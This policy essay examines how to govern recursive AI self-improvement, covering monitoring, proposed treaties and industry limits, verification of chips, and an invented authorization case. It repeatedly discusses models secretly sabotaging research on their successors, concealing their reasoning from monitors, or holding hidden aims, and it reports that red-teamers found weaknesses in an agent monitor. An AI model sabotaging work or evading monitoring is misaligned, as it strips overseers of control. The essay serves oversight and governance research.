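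The damage was limited, and the companies could fix the mistakes. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tests went as planned, but the incidents show that several of the most experienced developers were wrong about a fairly simple property of their own systems. A safety argument for a closed loop would need many claims that are harder to establish, including some about systems that do not exist yet.

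### No natural record, and weaker monitoring

Collider physicists could check their theories against the natural record of cosmic rays, but no natural process trains AI systems that then train their successors. Evolution and human science also produce improvements that lead to further improvements, but neither works on a timescale of months or through systems that people are trying to control.

The only direct evidence is the record of earlier AI systems, which is very short. If ten generations pass without a permanent loss of control, and each carries the same risk, the 95% upper bound on that risk is still 26% per generation. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 generations without such a loss. The calculation also assumes that later generations resemble earlier ones, but self-improvement is meant to make them different.

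A developer therefore has to rely on testing and monitoring the system itself, and monitoring is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Monitoring systems also have flaws of their own. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

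A clean record is less reassuring when monitoring is weaker. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly sabotaging the research on its successor. If monitoring had a 90% chance of catching sabotage and found none, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If monitoring had only a 50% chance of catching it, the estimate should fall to about 2.6%, and with a 20% chance, to about 4%. The record looks the same in all three cases, so the reviewer also has to know how good the monitoring is.

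A developer can estimate a monitor's detection rate by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor flags it. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and a result for one model may not hold for a more capable one. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 50% between one generation and the next, the monitor might again flag nothing, but the chance that it had missed sabotage would be about five times as high.

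## Proposals for international limits and authorization

Developers now decide for themselves how much AI research to hand over to AI. Researchers, governments and some developers have proposed shared limits instead. The proposals range from a treaty that could forbid large training runs for decades to promises by companies to slow down together.

### A halt enforced through computer chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants governments to stop anyone from building it until it can be built safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and think the halt could last decades.

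One proposed treaty would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using current AI.

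Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model. Developers also keep getting more out of the same amount of computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in three years would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is nearly seven times the computation used to train R1. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

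A council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but other powerful states could join later. Member states would track AI chips and monitor what people use them for. They would use sanctions and visa bans to pressure countries that refused to take part, and would disrupt those countries' projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. They believed the treaty would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warned that further AI progress could make it less effective. Companies have since handed much more of their research to AI agents, which can improve software without a huge training run. A treaty signed now would have to rely more on the research ban, which is probably harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

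### A pause when experts see an explosion coming

Forethought, a research organization that studies how society could handle very rapid AI progress, sketched a plan for an international convention at the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month at that time and host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and anything else that rapid progress had made urgent.

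The panel's announcement would turn a gradual process into a definite event, which Forethought thinks would make it easier for politicians to act. That partly solves the problem that self-improvement may have no obvious moment of launch. But the panel would have to act early enough that AI had not yet become dangerous or given one country overwhelming power, and late enough for world leaders to believe the evidence. A reader who commented on the plan worried that the panel might announce an intelligence explosion that was not happening, or that everyone might wait for one that never came while the dangers of gradual progress accumulated. Experts could easily disagree, since METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic varied widely with the method.

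A month is also very little time, given that the International Law Commission would allow governments six months just to reply to a notice. Forethought expects governments to do much of the drafting beforehand, AI to help with the rest, and delegates to extend the pause if they need to. But if they could not agree to extend it, development would resume just as it was becoming most dangerous. The plan also assumes that the explosion takes months or years. If it took only weeks, the convention might open too late.

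### Companies that would slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to slow AI progress without stopping it. First, outside evaluators would be placed inside each company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this because the law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

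Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because safety researchers could learn little from models too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Current models can do both, so researchers can study what goes wrong. Waiting therefore has more option value than it did in 2023, since its drawbacks are much the same but tests now provide more information. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

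In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace AI development more generally.

Anthropic called in June for a joint slowdown, so its own offer to pause would depend on the other leading developers. By November Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition had been met, and it would lose a great deal of money if it stopped.

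OpenAI has taken a similar position. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". He called for mandatory American safety rules and shared international standards on when development should slow or stop.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather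 never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future.

They tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a sensible test because monitoring has become much harder. But they did not specify where that limit lies, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. Constantin reports that they want shared rules partly so that careful developers do not fall behind, because OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

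### Perplexity as a yardstick

A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text consists of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gives the *i*-th token a probability *pᵢ* before seeing it. The model's loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower number means better predictions.

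Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mostly put it to use. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors judge the company's progress.

Measuring perplexity would reveal some improvements that the draft treaty's limit on computation would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A developer that gets a better model from the same number of operations would stay under a limit on computation, but the model's perplexity would be lower. However, inspectors would need access to the model to measure perplexity,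 whereas they can estimate computation from chips and electricity.

Four days after OpenAI's call, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He explained that loss would be a poor limit by itself because it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, compares older OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

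Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast capability improves when perplexity is held fixed, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take at most about 1.9 years under a fixed limit on perplexity. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

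Kaplan also worries about that shift because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to give a model aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He also points out that a company could easily evade the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker.

These are strong objections to a limit based only on perplexity, but Pachocki had proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan would also keep perplexity and add measurements of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity is still hard to use for OpenAI's aim of limiting AI relative to people. Language models already predict text better than people do, so a perplexity score cannot show how far a model exceeds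 human ability at anything else.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What triggers a decision | Who decides | Default | How others check | How the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft US–China treaty | A run above 10²² operations, or research towards superintelligence | Coalition authorities under a US–China council | Runs above 10²⁴ operations are banned | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | When people can build superintelligence safely |
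| Expert-panel convention | Experts announce that an explosion has begun | The panel, then mainly the US government | A one-month pause, then development resumes | States must pause verifiably to take part | After a month, unless delegates extend it |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Progress that outpaces safety work | Companies at first, then governments | Training continues at a slower pace | Evaluators inside companies | Evaluators confirm that safeguards are adequate |
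| OpenAI's evolving limits | A model nears the next capability limit | Developers together | Developers stay below the limit | Not specified | Developers show that safeguards are adequate |

Of the four proposals, only the draft treaty would immediately give an international body the power to refuse a particular training run. It is also the only one that makes prohibition the lasting default, so a deadlock between the United States and China would leave the ban in place, whereas a deadlock at the convention would leave no ban. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed the narrower check of requiring human sign-off for each successor model.

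### What governments have said

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, issued on 21 September 2026 by the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland, asked for mandatory testing of AI models before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI crossed a capability threshold. Leaders or ministers from 18 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also signed, as did the president of the European Commission.

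Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. That week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency. Without the United States and China, the signatories have little direct control over the companies most likely to automate AI research. Their call also focuses on testing before deployment, so, like most AI laws, it could miss AI that improves itself inside a company.

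Civil-society groups wanted a faster response. A week after the call, Brakel welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), but urged governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately and keep the limits in place until research had made it safe. He noted that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had asked for the same thing. He also wanted governments to invest in ways to verify how people use AI chips, and warned them not to shield companies from legal liability in return for the companies accepting inspectors.

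In November France led a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web, it includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight. That would be quick for diplomacy, but if Amodei's fear about AI agents is right, the danger could arrive before the framework is ready.

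The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A year later President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

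China has shown more interest in an international body, though not one that would authorize AI systems. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, emphasizing sharing the technology with poorer countries. During a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it would not give either government a say in whether the other launches an AI system.

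### The case against authorization

Some opponents of authorization take self-improvement seriously. The policy analyst Dean Ball accepted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, early 2026) that automated research might produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years. He still opposed mandatory safety standards at that stage because he doubted that officials could design good ones and thought bad ones might make companies less safe.

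Nobody yet knows which safeguards work, and AI progress may soon change which ones are possible. Kaplan's figures support Ball, because a measure that looked reasonable would have stopped the less capable model. An international treaty would be even harder to correct than a national law. But Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody knows where the danger begins, the limit should be low, and governments can adjust it later. Forethought would delay writing most of the rules until people understood the situation better, while Lehane argues that governments should act now and improve imperfect rules as they learn.

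Uncertainty about which rules would work is a good reason to avoid detailed instructions on how to train a model. It is a weaker reason to let companies hand over control of research, since they do not know which safeguards work either. Ball instead proposes that private auditors check whether companies keep their own safety promises, much as accountants check their finances. He estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Auditors could catch a company that broke a promise, but not one whose promises were too weak. Ball discloses that he advises several organizations in this field and owns a small stake in one, an AI insurance startup.

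Authorization could also protect the leading companies from competition. A large developer can pay for lawyers and evaluators and survive long delays, while a new one may not be able to. Ball warns that the industry could also capture the auditors, and that both might then lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to the handful of rich laboratories with the most capable models, and not to startups. But a startup would then have to meet the full requirements just as it began to threaten the leaders. The draft treaty would go further, letting the leading companies keep selling models they had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations while preventing anyone else from training one to compete. A temporary limit on capability would protect the leaders less, because their rivals could catch up while it lasted.

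If careful developers obey a limit and others ignore it, the careless ones gain an advantage. Scher and colleagues agree that this would defeat a partial ban. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before somebody else did. They propose including every country and tracking the chips, which are expensive, specialized and needed in the thousands for the most advanced models. Amodei would keep restricting exports of AI chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. The restrictions would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a shared limit is meant to keep it behind. As for the convention, Forethought admits that a month's pause would give other countries a month to steal the leading models,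 but expects most countries to gain more by taking part.

The hardest problem for supporters may be the power of the authorizing body. Whoever can permit superintelligence can also influence who builds it and on what terms. Under the draft treaty, that power would initially belong to two governments, which would also monitor chips, question researchers and sabotage projects elsewhere. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they consider the present race more dangerous in this respect too. Forethought would leave the United States largely in charge of the convention because it doubts that any American government would accept less.

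Lehane replies that power is already concentrated in a few companies that set most of their own rules, and that publicly accountable standards would spread it more widely. He is right about the companies, but moving their power to a council of two governments would not necessarily make it more accountable. The danger would be greater if the body that authorized launches also built the superintelligent system, because owning the system would give it far more power and a strong reason to approve the launch. A body that could only refuse launches might still block something valuable or favour its members' own companies.

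## The parts of a defensible procedure, tried on an example

No published proposal covers every step from a developer's application to a decision by representatives of the people at risk. But most parts of such a procedure are easy to describe, because each addresses something that went wrong in an earlier case.

| Part | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A trigger that applies before the step | US biosecurity advisers examined the altered bird flu viruses only when the papers were ready |
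| A written safety case from the applicant | No public document from before Trinity gives the margin of error that anyone accepted |
| Burden of proof on the applicant | The Challenger engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe |
| Reviewers whom others choose and pay | Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC panel |
| A funded opposing team | Finding the panel's mistakes was left to volunteers such as Kent |
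| A risk ceiling fixed in advance | Neither collider review said what result would stop the machine |
| Publication, with narrow secrecy | The atmospheric ignition report stayed secret for decades |
| A decision by representatives of those exposed | CERN's 20 member states decided for everyone else |
| Permission in stages | The White House ruled on finished nuclear spacecraft, weeks before launch |
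| Expiry | The 1999 reviewers did not say how long their conclusions would hold |

A collider starts when someone switches it on, but for self-improving AI someone has to define the trigger. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) note that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. They held a workshop where 20 experts agreed on two thresholds by which developers should have safeguards ready. A developer reaches one of them when losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than losing half of its researchers and engineers. But Clymer and colleagues meant the thresholds as aids to communication, not as triggers, and they warn that most of the safeguards take more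 than two years to prepare.

A change in permissions makes a better legal trigger. A developer would have to apply before letting an AI system choose or train its successor without a person's approval. The developer could try to avoid this by keeping a person who approves everything. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares that person to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque system has labelled the defendant "high-risk" and will probably defer to it. An authority could test for this by slipping faulty proposals in among the real ones. If the developer's staff approve most of the faulty ones, human approval has become a formality and the developer has to apply.

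The power to choose reviewers helps only if someone uses it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, may request an outside review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) that the Trust had not done so. Under the procedure, the authority would appoint the reviewers for every application and pay them from a levy on all developers.

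The risk ceiling should cover all the permissions in force in a given year, so that nobody can get around it by splitting up a project.

Secrecy should cover only details that would help someone build or steal a dangerous system. Companies now decide for themselves what to keep secret. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment came in the same month that the company hoped to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A better example is METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated in it that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the redactions matter without revealing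 what was redacted. The representatives who vote on an application should see the full version.

### What a safety case can support

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe by automating research". It divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. Safety cases for AI are recent, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) proposes rebuilding them with methods from those older industries. Its example is a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

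Developers can argue that a model cannot do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. They have mostly relied on the first two arguments. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company meant the argument to apply also to future models within a stated scope. A permission could have the same kind of scope. It would end on a fixed date, or earlier if a model went beyond that scope.

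METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside review of a safety case for self-improvement. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, so the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have thought the chance was 40%.

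Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five, and four settled on the lowest option. The company also counted the fifth as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. METR noticed this and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if people chose the direction and AI did everything else.

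METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. A system that improves itself inside a company would have no such record of public use.

The review also shows how much independence reviewers still lack. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it did not use that right or remove anything from the text. METR wants companies in future reviews to be able to redact sensitive details but not to block a whole review.

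An application for closed-loop self-improvement would need several claims that nobody can yet support:

- The system cannot do serious harm. This argument gets weaker as the system improves, and improvement is the purpose of the application.
- Monitoring will catch sabotage by successors. Developers can measure a monitor's detection rate only on models that exist, and recent models have become harder to monitor.
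- Each successor will keep acceptable aims. No test can show that a current model has no hidden aims, let alone that a model it designs will have none.
- AI can check the safety of later generations when people no longer can. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Conitzer adds that building a fully automated safety researcher would be the last piece of safety work that people did, so they would have to get it right without its help.

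It is also unclear what such a case would have to rule out. At an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for starting RSI. Its members suggested conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, still mostly confined to computers. It might run factories and robots but reason in ways that people can follow. Or people might be unable to understand what it was doing at all. Better computer security would help with the first outcome but do little about the last. An applicant should therefore have to say which outcomes its safety case covers and why the others will not happen, though Conitzer does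 not know how anyone would argue that the others will not happen.

### Voting when a major power objects

The authority's voting rules matter most when the United States or China disagrees with everyone else. Three existing bodies handle such disagreements very differently.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 governments that decides most questions by simple majority, without a veto. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, even though Russia and China voted against. But the board could not make Iran comply, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The agency also has least control over the five recognized nuclear powers, which have the most dangerous technology and choose which of their sites to offer for inspection. *Global Governance of High-Risk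 Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) notes that nuclear experts have warned about the differences between their field and AI.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, but the two states involved cannot take part. The inspected state can hide sensitive equipment from view and delay full access for four and a half days. It could not move a large data center in that time, but it could copy a model elsewhere and delete the original. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever demanded such an inspection.

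The United Nations Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 to make a decision, and any of its five permanent members can veto it. The effect of a veto depends on whether a launch is legal by default. If a launch needs the council's approval, the United States could veto a Chinese launch, but if it is legal until the council forbids it, China could veto the ban.

| Rule | A major power opposes another country's launch | A major power wants to launch despite opposition |
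|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, as at the atomic energy agency | The majority can approve it anyway | The majority can refuse but cannot enforce the refusal |
| Challenge inspection, as for chemical weapons | The power can demand an inspection, but this does not stop the launch | It cannot legally refuse an inspection, but it can delay or defy one |
| Veto, with launches illegal by default | The power can block the launch | The launch stays illegal |
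| Veto, with launches legal by default | The launching country can veto a ban if it is a permanent member | It can veto any ban on its own launch |

Governments have already used a default to get around the veto. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it arranged for them to return after a complaint unless the council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could veto their return. The sanctions returned this way in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections.

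An AI authority could use the same method by making launches illegal unless the council approves them, and letting every approval expire unless the council renews it. Approval might require the votes of two-thirds of the member states, representing two-thirds of the world's people. No country could then block a launch alone, but China and India could together, since they have about 35% of the world's population.

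The United States and China would probably refuse to join without a veto. A veto over approvals is tolerable because it can only prevent launches. In the earlier voting model, two parties with vetoes would wrongly block a beneficial launch only half as often as five would. Neither country should have a veto over inspections or over suspending a permission, since it could use one to protect its own dangerous project. No voting rule can make a major power obey, so the other members would have to rely on sanctions, control of the chip supply and that country's own fear of the outcome.

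### What inspectors could check

How good verification must be depends on why a government might cheat. Conitzer models two parties, each of which gains 1 by launching, while every launch does both of them an expected harm of *r*. If the risks add up and *r* is 3/4, each party does better by launching no matter what the other does, but if both launch, each ends up with −1/2, compared with 0 if neither does. In this situation, inspectors have to catch cheats, and the penalties have to outweigh the gain from cheating.

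Now suppose that *r* is 3/2 and that two launches are no more dangerous than one, because the technology is either deadly for everyone or safe for everyone. Each party then prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would give up candles if the other did, but once one has lit some, the other might as well do the same. Inspectors have an easier job here, because they only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back. Convincing governments of the danger may therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection technology would.

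Verification starts with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the machines essential to chipmaking.

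Hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because these sites need unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site above that size and none of the four below it. But if the owner deliberately hides a site, inspectors cannot rule out one as large as 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

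Inspectors have simpler tools inside a known data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing the building's power use with what those chips should need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding security cameras and checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. Inspectors may also be able to tell from power use whether the chips are training a model or serving users.

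Some of the more technical methods are nearly ready, and others are only designs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software could check a chip's rough location by timing its replies to a few dozen servers, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. H100 chips already count their own operations, but they would need extra circuitry to enforce a limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that governments that distrust each other could check it later.

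None of these methods shows whether a person or an AI chose the next model's design, which the trigger depends on. To find out, inspectors have to work inside the company, reading its code, records and permissions. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Scher also suggests having AI screen a developer's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But someone would have to make sure that the screening covered all the code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI.

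Whistleblowers may be the best way to find what inspectors cannot see. The American financial regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for reporting illegal AI research, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 98% with 200 people, but only 33% with 20. Automation would therefore make secret projects less likely to be reported, because they would need fewer people.

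### An invented application

In this example, a developer already relies on its best model for most of its research. The developer applies for permission to let this model choose the design and data for its successor, train it and hand the research over to it. Each successor would do the same, for up to ten generations in a year. Staff would watch but would not approve each step.

In its safety case, the developer estimates the total risk of permanently losing control at one in a million. The authority publishes the case but withholds the details of the training method. It appoints five reviewers and gives an opposing team three months with the model. Years earlier, the authority's members had set the ceiling at one in 10,000 per year for all permissions combined. If losing control killed everyone, that ceiling would allow about 800,000 expected deaths a year, which many people would consider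 far too lax.

The reviewers see a 20% chance that the safety case is flawed, mainly because it assumes that monitoring will work as well on the successors as on the current model. If it is flawed, they put the chance of disaster at 5%. By the formula for argument failure, the overall risk is

(0.8 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.01

or 1%, which is 100 times the ceiling. The opposing team then looks for flaws. Suppose that it would find a real flaw 70% of the time, and finds none. The chance of a flaw falls to

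(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

and the overall risk falls to 0.35%, which is still 35 times too high. For the team's failure to find a flaw to be enough by itself, the team would have to catch more than 99% of real flaws, and nobody could show that it does.

| Evidence or change to the request | Chance of a flaw | Disaster if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application as filed | 20% | 5% | 1% |
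| Developer lowers its own estimate to zero | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Opposing team gets sabotage past the monitor | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Opposing team finds no flaw | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| No flaw found, and people must approve each successor | 7% | 0.5% | 0.035% |
| No flaw found, and the request covers one small, isolated successor | 7% | 0.01% | 0.0007% |

Only the last version passes, at about one in 140,000, because a mistake about a small, isolated model would probably be reversible. The council refuses the original request and permits this smaller one for six months. The current model may design and train one small successor on a cluster with no outside connection, but the developer may not use the successor for further research.

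Both models must pass a test that neither can change. Similarly, *ReSI* (2026) lets a system repeatedly improve its own safety but requires it to pass the same fixed check before each change takes effect. Inspectors also examine the cluster's connections themselves, because in 2026 several companies wrongly believed that their test environments were isolated.

Before the trial starts, the developer has to predict how the successor will behave and how much of the planted sabotage its monitor will catch. If the predictions are wrong, the reviewers should consider a flaw more likely, even if the trial did no harm. If the predictions are correct, the developer can apply to try a larger model or a second generation, but success with a small model is weak evidence about a much more capable one.

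The decision is sensitive to the chance that a flaw leads to disaster, which nobody can measure. A reviewer who put that chance at 0.1% instead of 5% would have approved all ten generations once the opposing team found nothing, with an overall risk of 0.007%. The authority therefore has to decide beforehand how to combine the reviewers' estimates. It might use the second-highest of the five, so that a single unusually worried or unusually confident reviewer could not decide the outcome alone. The reviewers would also have to publish their reasons so that the developer could respond to them and the public could check them.

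### Where the procedure could still fail

A secret project could avoid the procedure. If an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 could exceed the draft US–China treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would take about a month. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty would require any group of more than 16 such chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the limit, so the rule makes sense if inspectors can enforce it.

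Research needs even less equipment than training. Scher cites a study which found that developers created about half of the methods behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them. Verification can probably delay such a project and make it smaller, but it cannot guarantee that none exists.

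The improvement loop might also run faster than the review. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic the finished text on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. In November Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this would do much to prevent a runaway loop. The promise guarantees a gap between generations, but 14 days is much less than METR needed to review one section of one report.

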